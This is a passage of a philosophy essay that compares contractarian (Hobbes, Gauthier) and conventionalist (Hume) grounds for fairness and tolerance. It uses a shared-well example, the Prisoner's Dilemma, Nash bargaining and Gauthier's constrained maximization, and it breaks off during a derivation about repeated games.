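# Grounding Fairness and Tolerance in Rational Self-Interest Rather Than Moral Sentiment

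## The question and the games used to study it

Most societies have rules about sharing and about leaving other people's ways of life alone, and philosophers have long disagreed about what sustains those rules. Some point to self-interest, arguing that people keep the rules because they benefit from doing so. Others point to feelings such as sympathy and resentment, or to principles that people could justify to one another.

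Two neighbours share a well that holds enough water for both households if each takes half, but nobody guards it at night. Each also thinks the other's religion is false and its rites offensive, and either could pull down the other's shrine in an evening. Why should each take only half the water and leave the other's worship alone?

### Explanation and justification

Each question can be a request for an explanation or for a justification. An explanation identifies what in fact leads the neighbours to accept the norm, which might be childhood habit, fear of a feud or fondness for the other family's children. A justification gives them a good reason to accept it, whether or not they accept it for that reason. The two are easy to confuse, and an answer that works as one can fail completely as the other.

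Suppose the split were three quarters to one quarter. Sixty years ago one grandfather beat the other in a fight, and the losing family has since raised its children to think a quarter is their due. That story explains why they accept the smaller share but gives them no reason to think it fair, and once they learn the story they may well stop accepting it. Some philosophers have made this sort of argument about whole societies. Charles Mills and Carole Pateman describe actual historical agreements to set up and maintain white supremacy and male dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* points out that they use these contracts to explain and condemn the status quo, not to justify it.

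Self-interest can also give people a reason to follow a rule without explaining why they follow it. An economist might show that halving the water leaves both households better off over twenty years than any other rule they could keep. If the proof is sound, both neighbours have a reason to halve the water. But neither has ever done the calculation. They halve it because their mothers did, so the proof doesn't explain their behaviour.

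Moehler's *Contractarianism* begins with Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, who reports what he takes to be the common view of morality. On this view, people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and they most fear being wronged with no means of redress. Since few are strong enough to dominate everyone else, they settle for a compromise and agree to punish anyone who breaks it. Glaucon then imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible. He thinks anyone wearing it would take what they liked from the market stalls, and the moral person would behave exactly like the immoral one.

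According to Moehler, a moral theory must both justify the rules and give people sufficient reason to comply with them. Glaucon's story justifies the rules fairly well, since nearly everyone is better off with them than without them. But it gives the wearer of the ring little reason to comply, because he can benefit from everyone else's restraint without restraining himself. Similarly, each neighbour has a reason to want a rule of halves, but may have no self-interested reason to keep it when he could take more than his half unseen at night.

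### Fairness, tolerance, self-interest and sentiment

A *fairness norm* is a shared rule for dividing the gains and burdens of living or working together, such as splitting them equally or allotting water in proportion to household size. People care about the reasons for a division as well as the size of their share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as 90% of people keep off it. A rule that let a privileged racial minority walk on the grass would not harm the lawn. Someone outside the minority might still object to race being the basis for the exemption, and might prefer a rule under which nobody walks on the grass, even though they couldn't walk on it under either rule.

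*Tolerance* is refraining from suppressing something one objects to, though one could. Someone who doesn't mind a neighbour's shrine is indifferent to it, whereas a tolerant person thinks the shrine is wrong but has another reason, strong enough in the circumstances, to leave it standing. That reason has limits, since a rite that fouled the well would presumably be more than either neighbour could tolerate. A person who puts up with the shrine only because he is powerless is enduring it, not tolerating it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, members of a weak minority can still be tolerant if they hold that they would not suppress the others even if they had the power.

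*Rational self-interest* means choosing what best serves one's own aims, without assuming any concern for others. Those aims can be lofty, such as saving one's own soul. The definition does not imply that people are in fact selfish. Philosophers who argue from self-interest leave out any taste for behaving morally because they want to derive morality from something else. If they started with people who already liked being fair, they would be assuming much of their conclusion.

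A *moral sentiment* is a feeling, such as sympathy, guilt or resentment, that moves people to judge and act morally. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought people are mainly self-interested but also naturally care about others' interests to some degree. *Sentimentalism* is the stronger view that moral judgement and motivation rest on moral sentiments. Self-interest and moral sentiment can produce the same behaviour. One neighbour may stop at half because he fears reprisals, and the other because she can't bear the thought of the children next door going thirsty.

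### Contractarianism and contractualism

Philosophers who ground norms in agreement fall into two camps. *Contractarianism*, the view of Thomas Hobbes and, in modern times, David Gauthier, holds that moral norms are those self-interested people would agree to and keep for their own advantage. *Contractualism*, which descends from Immanuel Kant and includes John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, holds that moral principles are those that one can justify to each person. People in both camps want to justify themselves to others, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they differ in why. A contractarian uses justification to get others to do what serves his interests, while a contractualist sees wanting to justify oneself as part of being a moral agent at all. If one neighbour hires armed guards and no longer needs the other's goodwill, his reason for stopping at half weakens and perhaps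 disappears on a contractarian view, but on a contractualist view he owes the other neighbour the same justification as before. Writers use the labels inconsistently, as Moehler complains, and some apply "contractualism" to every theory based on agreement. Moehler also distinguishes conventionalism, Hume's view that norms grow out of what people actually do, with no imagined contract.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

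Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes these disputes more exactly. The best-known game is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. At the well, a player cooperates by drawing half and defects by coming back at night for more. The table gives the payoffs, with A's first.

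| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call these the "conventional" values, which Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

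Mutual defection is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. For a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, so payoffs of 50, 4, 2 and 1 would pose the same problem. Their sizes matter when the same players meet repeatedly. With the conventional numbers, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation.

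Tolerance can have the same structure. Two neighbours may each most want to worship freely while suppressing the other, and may each prefer a feud to being suppressed without retaliating. Suppression is then the better choice for each, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual tolerance to a feud. Whether real religious conflicts have this structure is an empirical question. Some people may not want to suppress anybody, and so face no dilemma.

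The payoffs also have to include everything the players care about. Suppose A would feel guilty about cheating a cooperator, and the guilt is as bad for her as losing 3 points. Her payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 to 2, so she now does better by cooperating if B cooperates. If B feels the same, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. A sentimentalist can therefore say that decent people are rarely in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. The contractarian has the harder job of finding a reason to cooperate when guilt doesn't lower the payoff for defecting.

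### The ultimatum and dictator games

Experimenters can set the payments in a game, but they have to find out what the players care about. Two very simple games help them do this. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) introduced the *ultimatum game*, in which two people have a sum of money to divide, say 100. Player A proposes to give player B some amount *x* and keep 100 − *x*. Both receive these amounts if B accepts, and nothing if B rejects. They play only once, so B can't reject a poor offer to get a better one next time.

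If player B cared only about money, B would accept any offer above zero. If player A also cared only about money and expected this, A would offer the smallest amount possible. Rejecting a positive offer costs B money, so it suggests that B cares about something else, or perhaps has misunderstood the game.

A generous offer is harder to interpret, because A may want to be fair or may just fear a refusal. The *dictator game* removes that fear because A again divides a sum of money, but B can't refuse the division. EconPort, an online economics handbook, therefore treats the dictator game as a control for the ultimatum game. If A has $10 to divide and cares only about money, A keeps all of it. Anything A gives away must come from some other motive, which could be sympathy or a wish to look good to the experimenter, but the rules alone aren't enough to identify it.

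Both games can help explain why players behave as they do. If every player A in the world gave away half, we would learn something about the players, but we still would not know whether a player who kept everything had a good reason to give.

### Bargaining and the disagreement point

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players already know what cooperation would be. The neighbours must also agree on this, since half each is only one of many divisions that would leave both better off than no arrangement. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, modelled this mathematically using the payoffs that each possible agreement would give the two parties and the payoffs they get if they fail to agree, called the *disagreement point*. Because an agreement needs both parties' consent, either one can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

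Write *u₁* and *u₂* for the two parties' payoffs from an agreement, and *d₁* and *d₂* for their payoffs at the disagreement point. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement, among those that leave neither party worse off than no agreement, that maximizes the product of their gains:

(*u₁* − *d₁*) × (*u₂* − *d₂*)

Suppose the village will seal the well unless the neighbours agree, so each gets 0 without a deal. The water is 1 unit, and each neighbour's payoff equals his share. If one takes *t*, the other takes 1 − *t*, and the product of their payoffs is *t*(1 − *t*). The product is 0.09 at a split of 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.24 at 0.6 to 0.4. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at half each, so the solution is an equal split.

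Nash used the product, rather than the sum or some other formula, because it gives the only rule that meets four conditions. The parties do not settle on an agreement if another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. The units used to measure each person's payoff make no difference. And if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they still choose it after some of the other options are removed.

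The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix it with (1, 1) by lottery and get a larger product, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). So the set of agreements fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose outer edge is the line where the payoffs sum to 2. In the larger set, symmetry requires equal payoffs, and (1, 1) is the only equal division that wastes no gains. (1, 1) remains the choice when the extra options are removed.

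Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but he derived the equal split from the assumption that both parties are equally skilled at bargaining, which is not obviously a moral idea. He also considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, but the neighbours can wreck each other's shrines. Without a deal they may face a feud, and whichever would suffer less in it starts the bargaining with an advantage.

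Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that one can read a bargaining rule either as a description of what negotiators will do or as a prescription of the kind an arbitrator might give, and attributes the descriptive reading to Nash. The choice of reading matters a good deal when the parties differ in their attitudes to risk. Doubling one neighbour's payoff from every litre leaves the division at half each, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. But suppose one neighbour is more cautious, so that his payoff is the square root of his share, while the other's payoff still equals her share. The solution then gives him a third of the water and her two thirds. This is plausible as a forecast, since a nervous bargainer will often settle for less, but it would be strange for an arbitrator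 to justify giving him a smaller share on the grounds that he worries more.

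## Hobbes and Gauthier: fairness as a bargain between self-interested people

Glaucon's ring lets its wearer steal unseen and so escape the usual penalty. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes raised the same problem without magic, through a character he called the Foole. The Foole grants that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking one is unjust. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since it is rational for each person to pursue his own good and breaking a covenant can serve it.

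Suppose the two neighbours agree to take turns clearing silt from the well. A has done her week of digging, and now it is B's turn. B already has the clean water he wanted from the agreement, so why should he dig?

Hobbes replies that B would be running a foolish risk. People need allies to survive, and a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies will find some only if others misjudge him, which he can't count on. Some cheats do prosper, but Hobbes thinks we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee when making it. By that standard they still chose badly, like someone who stakes his house at roulette and wins.

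This argument works best against a Foole who announces his opinions or cheats where people can see him. It is much weaker against one who keeps quiet and cheats only when he is unlikely to be caught, like the "sensible knave" David Hume described a century later. If B has a lot to gain by shirking and little chance of being discovered, the risk may be worth taking. Hobbes also wanted a powerful sovereign to punish people who break covenants, but a sovereign can't punish a breach that nobody notices. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, observes that Hobbes tried to rely on external constraints alone, whereas David Gauthier argued that rational people would also constrain themselves.

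### Gauthier's answer to the Foole

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends the traditional idea that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. A rational constraint on self-interest sounds like a contradiction, because economists usually equate rationality with pursuing one's own interest.

Gauthier begins with a perfectly competitive market, where constraint would be pointless because people who look only after themselves reach an outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. He calls such a market a "morally free zone". According to *Glaucon's Problem*, an essay on his work, he thinks morality "arises from market failure". The well is a small example of such failure, because a neighbour who draws extra water at night harms the other household without compensating it.

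Gauthier leaves sympathy out of his argument, although he knows that people feel it. Morris quotes his remark that morals by agreement have a "non-tuistic rationale", meaning that the argument for them assumes no concern for the other party's interests. Gauthier adds that they can still bind people who do care about each other. He thinks we must be able to show that our moral feelings *could* grow out of valuing cooperation and seeing what it requires, though he doesn't claim that they actually grew out of self-interest. If we can't show this, they would be "dysfunctional feelings of which we should be well rid". So his theory is mainly a justification, and evidence that people are kind does not refute it.

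There is also a practical reason to keep fondness out of the bargaining. If A is fond of B's children, she may settle for a quarter of the water. Ann Cudd and Seena Eftekhari's *Contractarianism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Dimock's argument that women are especially at risk of this, since most cultures train girls to put others first. Hubin objects that actual people do have such attachments and may not be willing to keep a bargain designed for people without them.

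Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what serves him best, given what he expects others to do. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with others disposed to cooperate, even when cheating would serve her better. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* (2016), explains that a constrained maximizer follows a joint strategy, a plan that gives each person a part, as long as she is assured that the others will play their parts.

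A constrained maximizer will defect if she expects the other player to defect. She also differs from a straightforward maximizer with good long-term judgement, who may keep plenty of agreements because he values his reputation or expects to meet the same people again. The two behave differently when those reasons no longer apply. If people play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times and know which round is the last, a straightforward maximizer will defect in the tenth round, while two constrained maximizers who recognise each other will still cooperate.

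### When constraint pays

Gauthier then asks which disposition better serves a person's own interests. Suppose a player gets 1 for cheating a cooperator, 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with someone who cheats. Gauthier assumes that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions with better than chance accuracy but sometimes make mistakes.

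Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained maximizer fools and exploits her.

A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*. They get 0.6 each if they recognise each other, and otherwise both defect and get 0.2. With probability 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximizer, and gets 0 if he fools her and 0.2 if he doesn't. Her average payoff is therefore

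0.2 + 0.4*rp* − 0.2(1 − *r*)*q*

A straightforward maximizer gets 1 when he exploits someone and 0.2 the rest of the time, so he averages

0.2 + 0.8*rq*

The first figure is larger than the second when

*p*/*q* > (1 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) + (1 − *r*)(0.2)/(*r*(0.6 − 0.2))

Gauthier's general formula is the same, with letters in place of 0.6 and 0.2. The table gives the value that *p*/*q* has to exceed for different values of *r*. The last two columns show the average payoffs when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so that *p*/*q* is 4.

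| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained maximizer's average | Straightforward maximizer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 0.484 | 0.344 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.340 | 0.280 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.196 | 0.216 |

With these numbers, constraint is the better strategy only if more than a fifth of the population practises it. Even when almost everyone does, *p* has to be more than twice *q*. If cheats could pass for honest people as easily as honest people recognised each other, *p* and *q* would be equal and cheating would always be the better strategy.

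A ring that hid B's actions would not help him much if A could judge his character before agreeing to share the well. B would need a ring that hid his character, and Gauthier has no argument that someone with such a ring should be honest. Gauthier's reply to the Foole therefore depends on how well people can judge one another. Sugden points out that Gauthier supports this part of his case only with informal speculation about how translucent people are and how many are already disposed to cooperate.

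The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that two constrained maximizers either both cooperate or both defect, though one might trust the other without being trusted in return. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the argument to allow for accidental exploitation but still finds it defective. He argues that it works only for a single rational person joining a population of simple rule-followers.

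The formula treats *r* as fixed, and Gauthier asks his reader to take other people's dispositions as given. But if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they all choose. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, if 30% of a population start as constrained maximizers, everyone else has a reason to join them, but if only 10% do, the constrained maximizers have a reason to give up constraint. Universal constraint and universal cheating are both stable, and a newcomer can't use the formula to work out which one the others are moving toward.

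Gauthier accepts part of this, conceding that it would not be in anyone's interest to be a constrained maximizer "in a world of Fooles". Sugden reads him as offering practical advice for the world we live in. The advice is good for each person as things stand, becomes better as more people take it, and leaves everyone better off if they all do. This is a reasonable case for being honest where most people already are, but it gives no one a reason to go first where most people cheat.

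### The terms of the bargain

The argument so far is only that people should keep mutually beneficial agreements, but many agreements would benefit both neighbours. In 1986 Gauthier chose between them with a rule he called *minimax relative concession*. Each party's largest possible claim is the most they could gain from an agreement without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. Their relative concession is the fraction of that gain they give up. The rule selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. According to Cudd and Eftekhari, the idea is that a bargainer who wants as much as she can get will still accept a concession that looks reasonable compared with everyone else's.

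Suppose the best available agreements give one neighbour a payoff of *x* and the other a payoff of *y* = 1 − *x*², and both get 0 without a deal. Each could claim at most 1, so their relative concessions are 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*. The larger concession is smallest when the two are equal, so *x* = 1 − *x*². Each neighbour therefore gets about 0.62, conceding about 38% of their maximum claim.

The Nash solution instead maximizes the product of the payoffs, *x*(1 − *x*²), which gives the first neighbour about 0.58 and the second about 0.67. The first neighbour concedes 42% and the second 33%. The product is slightly higher than under Gauthier's rule, 0.385 against 0.382, but the first neighbour could complain of having conceded more.

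The rules also differ when some options disappear. Suppose every agreement that gives the first neighbour more than 0.7 becomes impossible. Neither rule had selected one of these agreements, and the Nash solution doesn't change. But Gauthier's rule now measures the first neighbour's concession from 0.7 instead of 1, so the agreement moves to about 0.51 for the first neighbour and 0.74 for the second. One can defend this by arguing that a person with less to hope for has less to claim. Still, it is odd that the first neighbour loses a sixth of their payoff because they can no longer get something they were never going to get.

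Both rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so the division depends heavily on how the parties reached that point. Suppose the neighbours are dividing 1 unit of water, but without a deal the stronger one will seize 0.3 by force and the rest will spoil in the fighting. With a disagreement point of 0.3 and 0, Gauthier's rule and Nash's both give the stronger neighbour 0.65 and the weaker 0.35. Lehning warns in *Right Constraints?* that bargaining is likely to carry any unfairness in the starting position into the outcome, as it does here.

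Gauthier's remedy is the *Lockean proviso*, which he adapted from John Locke's account of property. The proviso forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, but allows a person to worsen another's position if that is the only way to avoid worsening his own. The stronger neighbour gets his 0.3 by robbing the weaker, so that amount doesn't count towards his starting point in the bargain. Both therefore start from 0, and each gets half.

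The argument for the proviso is meant to be prudential. In Gauthier's story, masters who are tired of paying for whips and guards offer to free their slaves if the slaves will agree to go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off than under slavery, but once the guards have gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier argues that people cannot rationally accept and keep a bargain if they would stop complying as soon as the coercion behind it ended.

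The argument is good where the coercion actually ends, but less convincing where the strong can easily afford to keep their guards. The proviso also protects people only if the strong have something to gain by cooperating with them.

The bargain's contents also depend on what people most want from it. Jan Narveson, another contractarian, says we have reason to accept morality both because other people can prey on us and because we can gain by cooperating with them. Cudd and Eftekhari think that contractarians who put the fear of others first end up with something close to libertarianism. At the well, these contractarians might have the neighbours promise only to leave each other's shrines and water alone. If the gains from cooperation come first, the neighbours also have to agree on how to share them.

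Gauthier revised the theory in 2013. According to Cudd and Eftekhari, he now described the parties as rational cooperators instead of maximizers who constrain themselves, and he no longer treated their problem as one of bargaining. Rational cooperators won't settle for an outcome if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. They choose among the remaining outcomes by *maximin proportionate gain*. They calculate each person's gain from cooperation as a fraction of the most that person could have gained, then choose the outcome in which the smallest fraction is as large as possible.

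If the starting point and the maximum claims stay the same, the new rule also gives about 0.62 each in the example above, because a person's proportionate gain is 1 minus their relative concession. But Gauthier no longer tries to derive cooperation from ordinary maximizing. He offers a different account of rational action, in which leaving mutual benefits unclaimed is a mistake. The Foole can ask why he should adopt this account when he does better by maximizing.

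### Holding out for a fair share

A person can reliably keep agreements and still accept terrible ones. Gauthier calls a person *broadly compliant* if she will join any arrangement that leaves her better off than no cooperation, and *narrowly compliant* if she insists on at least a fair share. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, reconstructs Gauthier's argument for narrow compliance. If everyone were broadly compliant, some people would benefit from demanding most of the gains, and the rest would give in. People who insist on fair terms don't invite such demands, so Gauthier concluded that rational people would all be narrowly compliant.

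Kraus and Coleman found a gap in the argument, which Koons illustrates with a game for three people. If they all cooperate fairly, they get 5 each. If one demands the largest share and the other two hold out, those two cooperate without him and get 2 each, while he gets 0. But if one of the two gives in and deals with him as well, her payoff rises to 3 and his to 4, while the person still holding out stays at 2. Holding out discourages greed, which benefits everybody, but those who hold out forgo the extra payoff from dealing with him, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma among themselves.

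Koons repairs this by having people refuse unfair terms and also refuse to deal with anyone who would accept them, with anyone who would deal with such a person, and so on. In a group of three who all behave this way, if one becomes willing to accept unfair terms, her payoff falls from 5 to 0 because the other two refuse to deal with her. Under Gauthier's original definition, her payoff would have stayed at 5.

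Holding out can therefore be stable once everyone does it. But Koons's revised game has other equilibria, in which two people demand a larger share and get 4 each, while the third accepts 1 because refusing would leave her with nothing. Koons also points out that the strict disposition has infinitely many versions, one for each conception of fairness. People could insist equally strictly on half each or on a third for the younger household. Koons treats the choice between these versions as a coordination problem, and uses this to criticise Gauthier's defence of the Lockean starting point.

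### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Even if constrained maximization is the best disposition to have, it may not be rational to act on it every time. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get in dealings with similar people, and that once one has it, it is rational to act morally towards them. The second claim does not obviously follow from the first.

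In a well-known example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational. But while it lasts, the man tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children he loves, and Parfit thinks that what he does in this state is still irrational.

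Suppose A is a constrained maximizer. B has kept his side of an agreement and is about to leave the country for good, and A could break it without anyone finding out. Her disposition has already benefited her by winning B's trust. The Foole would tell her to break the agreement and take the money.

Gauthier can reply that if A were the sort of person to break the agreement, B would probably have noticed and refused to deal with her. This explains why A can't plan to get B's cooperation and then break the agreement, but not why she should keep it once B has kept his side. So Gauthier also rejects the standard behind the objection, which judges each act separately by its payoff. People who follow that standard end up with lower payoffs, and he thinks a standard of rationality should not have that result. Sugden quotes Gauthier's description of choosing a disposition as "a heuristic device".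 Nobody literally has to choose one. Gauthier's point is that the best way of making choices is the one that has the highest overall payoff.

Parfit's example shows that this can't be right for every useful disposition, and Gauthier later narrowed the claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so still leaves a person better off than if she had never adopted it. A passes this test because keeping her agreement gives her 0.6, whereas without it she would have had 0.2. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because the person would have been better off never making it. The test is sensible, but it doesn't answer the Foole, who compares the 0.6 with the 1 that A could have by cheating.

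Some game theorists, including Ken Binmore, say that Gauthier has misunderstood the Prisoner's Dilemma. On one common view, payoffs record what a player would choose, so a player who cooperates can't have had the payoffs in the table. Sugden replies that we can take payoffs to represent what people would prefer if no other player were involved. Definitions then can't settle whether people should act on those preferences in a game.

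Sugden defends constrained maximization with a puzzle about two footballers. A has the ball and can pass left or right, and B can run left or right to meet it. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance if they go different ways. They should both go right. But a player who asks only "What should I do, given what I expect him to do?" has no decisive reason to go right, because it is best for him only if his teammate does the same, and his teammate is in the same position. A coach's advice to go right makes sense as an answer to the question "What should *we* do?"

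Sugden calls this *team reasoning* and interprets constrained maximization as a version of it in which the team's plan is the bargain its members would strike. The usual theory of individual choice can't explain even the footballers' easy decision, so he thinks we shouldn't treat it as conclusive about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his view, people who follow a theory of choice should do at least as well as they could without it.

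I think... 

he will go right, so I will go right too. A footballer who has got that far has no temptation to do anything else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who becomes confident that the other will cooperate has found the best moment to cheat. Team reasoning tells both players what they should do together, but it does not give a player who cares only about his own payoff a reason to keep thinking as a member of the team.

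It is also unclear how anyone becomes a constrained maximizer. Koons says the argument assumes that people can change how they make decisions, and that they could get roughly the same effect by coming to dislike cheating more than anything else. But a strong dislike of cheating looks very much like a conscience. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explains how people internalise the disposition. Chiotis relies instead on social conventions that grow out of repeated dealings.

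### Agreements nobody made

Gauthier's bargain is hypothetical, so the neighbours never negotiated to minimize their relative concessions. Cudd and Eftekhari cite Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement.

Suppose A's son was ill last summer, and she would have promised B three quarters of the water for a year in return for using his cart to reach a doctor. B never offered the cart, and the boy recovered. The fact that she would have agreed gives A no reason to hand over the water now. A rational person would agree to almost anything in some imaginable circumstances, so Gauthier has to explain why his imagined bargain matters and A's doesn't.

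Cudd and Eftekhari explain that his defenders answer by treating the imagined bargain as a thought experiment for discovering what rationality requires of people who can benefit from agreeing with one another. It isn't supposed to bind anyone as a promise does. People have reason to comply because they benefit from cooperation, and the bargain only identifies the terms.

Sugden borrows an example of how this can work from the economist Thomas Schelling. A husband and wife lose each other in a department store. Each works out where they would have agreed to meet if they had discussed it beforehand, and goes there. Imagining an agreement helps them both get what they want.

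However, the couple both want to meet and hardly care where, while the neighbours care a good deal about their shares. If everyone in the village already expects a 60–40 split, the household with 60 gets the benefits of cooperation by keeping to that split, and needs a further reason to switch to the split ideal bargainers would choose. In 2013 Gauthier said that following the principles people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would find that attractive, but someone who cares only about his own payoff need not.

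### Whether symmetry brings fairness in by the back door

Cudd and Eftekhari describe a dilemma about the starting point of the bargain. If contractarians rely on moral norms to make it fair, it isn't clear what the agreement adds. If they put no constraints on it, the result may be what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". One way out is to assume that the parties are symmetrically situated and to argue that this assumption isn't a moral one.

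Nash's conditions give an equal split of the well partly because one of them requires parties in symmetrical situations to gain equally. Without that condition, we can weight A's gain at 0.9 and B's at 0.1 by maximizing *t*^0.9 × (1 − *t*)^0.1, where *t* is A's share. A then gets nine tenths of the water, and the other three conditions still hold. Other weights can produce any other split.

Cudd and Eftekhari cite Thrasher (2014), who argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint to which contractarians are not entitled, and Thoma (2015), who defends such assumptions. Cudd and Eftekhari also mention justifying these assumptions as a condition of rationality or on strategic grounds.

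According to the argument from rationality, if two people, A and B, are equally rational and in the same position, any reason for A to concede is equally a reason for B to concede. But this shows only that neither has a stronger reason to concede than the other. It doesn't follow that an equal split is the rational outcome, because there might be no single rational way to divide the gains.

Suppose the neighbours exchange offers, and each day without a deal hurts them both equally. Neither can gain by outwaiting the other, so they have some reason to settle near half. If A has a month's water in storage and B has enough for two days, the same reasoning gives A more, because A can wait longer. Strategic reasoning therefore supports symmetry only where the parties already have equal bargaining power.

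Sugden's defence of Gauthier creates a further difficulty. He agrees with Schelling that rational people may use any obvious clue to coordinate, even one that doesn't affect their payoffs. In an example of Gauthier's, two friends who have to meet at one of two equally good railway stations can choose the one with the busier service simply because it stands out. An equal split often stands out in the same way. But in a village where the older household has always taken two thirds, that division may stand out more, and neighbours who want to avoid a quarrel would then have a self-interested reason to accept it.

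## Hume and Binmore: fairness as a convention that pays

Gauthier asked self-interested people to pass up the gains from cheating. David Hume and, some 250 years later, the economist Ken Binmore thought people seldom have to make this sacrifice. On their account, a fairness norm is an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by keeping it as long as the others do.

### Hume's rowers

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume asks why a person should repay a loan. He thinks "because honesty requires it" is a good answer for people who already have the idea of honesty, but it can't explain where the idea came from. In his view an action is virtuous only because of the motive behind it, so there must be some motive for repaying other than the wish to be honest.

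Hume looks in human nature for a motive to repay a loan and doesn't find one. Self-love alone would lead the borrower to keep the money. Few people think about the public interest when they pay their debts, and a secret loan hardly affects the public anyway. Kindness to the lender won't motivate repayment if the lender is an enemy or a miser. So Hume concludes that the sense of justice "is not deriv'd from nature, but arises artificially", from education and human conventions.

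Hume therefore calls justice an *artificial virtue*, one that depends on a convention. By justice he mostly means respecting property and keeping promises, which is narrower than fairness in general. He insists that the rules are not arbitrary, because people are selfish, and generous mainly to their family and friends, and the things they want are scarce and easy to take. He gives water as an example of something too plentiful for anyone to bother owning, but the neighbours' well holds only just enough for two households.

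Self-interest causes the quarrels over possessions, and Hume thinks only self-interest is strong enough to stop them. Each person sees that he will do better by leaving other people's goods alone, provided they leave his alone. Nobody has to promise this, just as two men rowing a boat pull together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Promises couldn't be the foundation anyway, because people had to invent promising too. The rule about possessions takes hold slowly, as people find out what happens when they break it.

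The benefit of justice comes from the whole practice, and a single just act may do society no good. Returning a fortune to a miser, for example, helps only the miser. In *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume compares benevolence to a wall, which rises a little with each stone, and justice to a vault, where each stone would fall without the support of the others.

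According to the *Treatise*, "self-interest is the original motive to the establishment of justice", and people later come to approve of justice morally because they sympathise with those whom injustice harms.

The example of the rowers makes keeping to a convention look a little too easy. A man who stops pulling sends his own boat in circles, so he gains nothing by stopping, but a neighbour who goes back to the well at night gets more water.

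### Why repetition helps

Hume gives an example closer to the well in *Of the obligation of promises*: "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow." Each farmer needs the other's help, but whoever helps first can't count on help in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

The farmers can cooperate because there will be other harvests. Hume says he can learn to help a man "without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresees that the man will return the favour to get another. After receiving help, the man does his part because he foresees the consequences of refusing.

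Game theory can make this exact. Suppose the neighbours play the Prisoner's Dilemma every night, with the same payoffs as before. Each draws half until the other takes more than half, then takes more than half every night after that. Game theorists call this the *grim strategy*.

Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if he is impatient, or if he thinks one of them might move away. If both go on cooperating, each gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets 5 tonight and 1 every night afterwards, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

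δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

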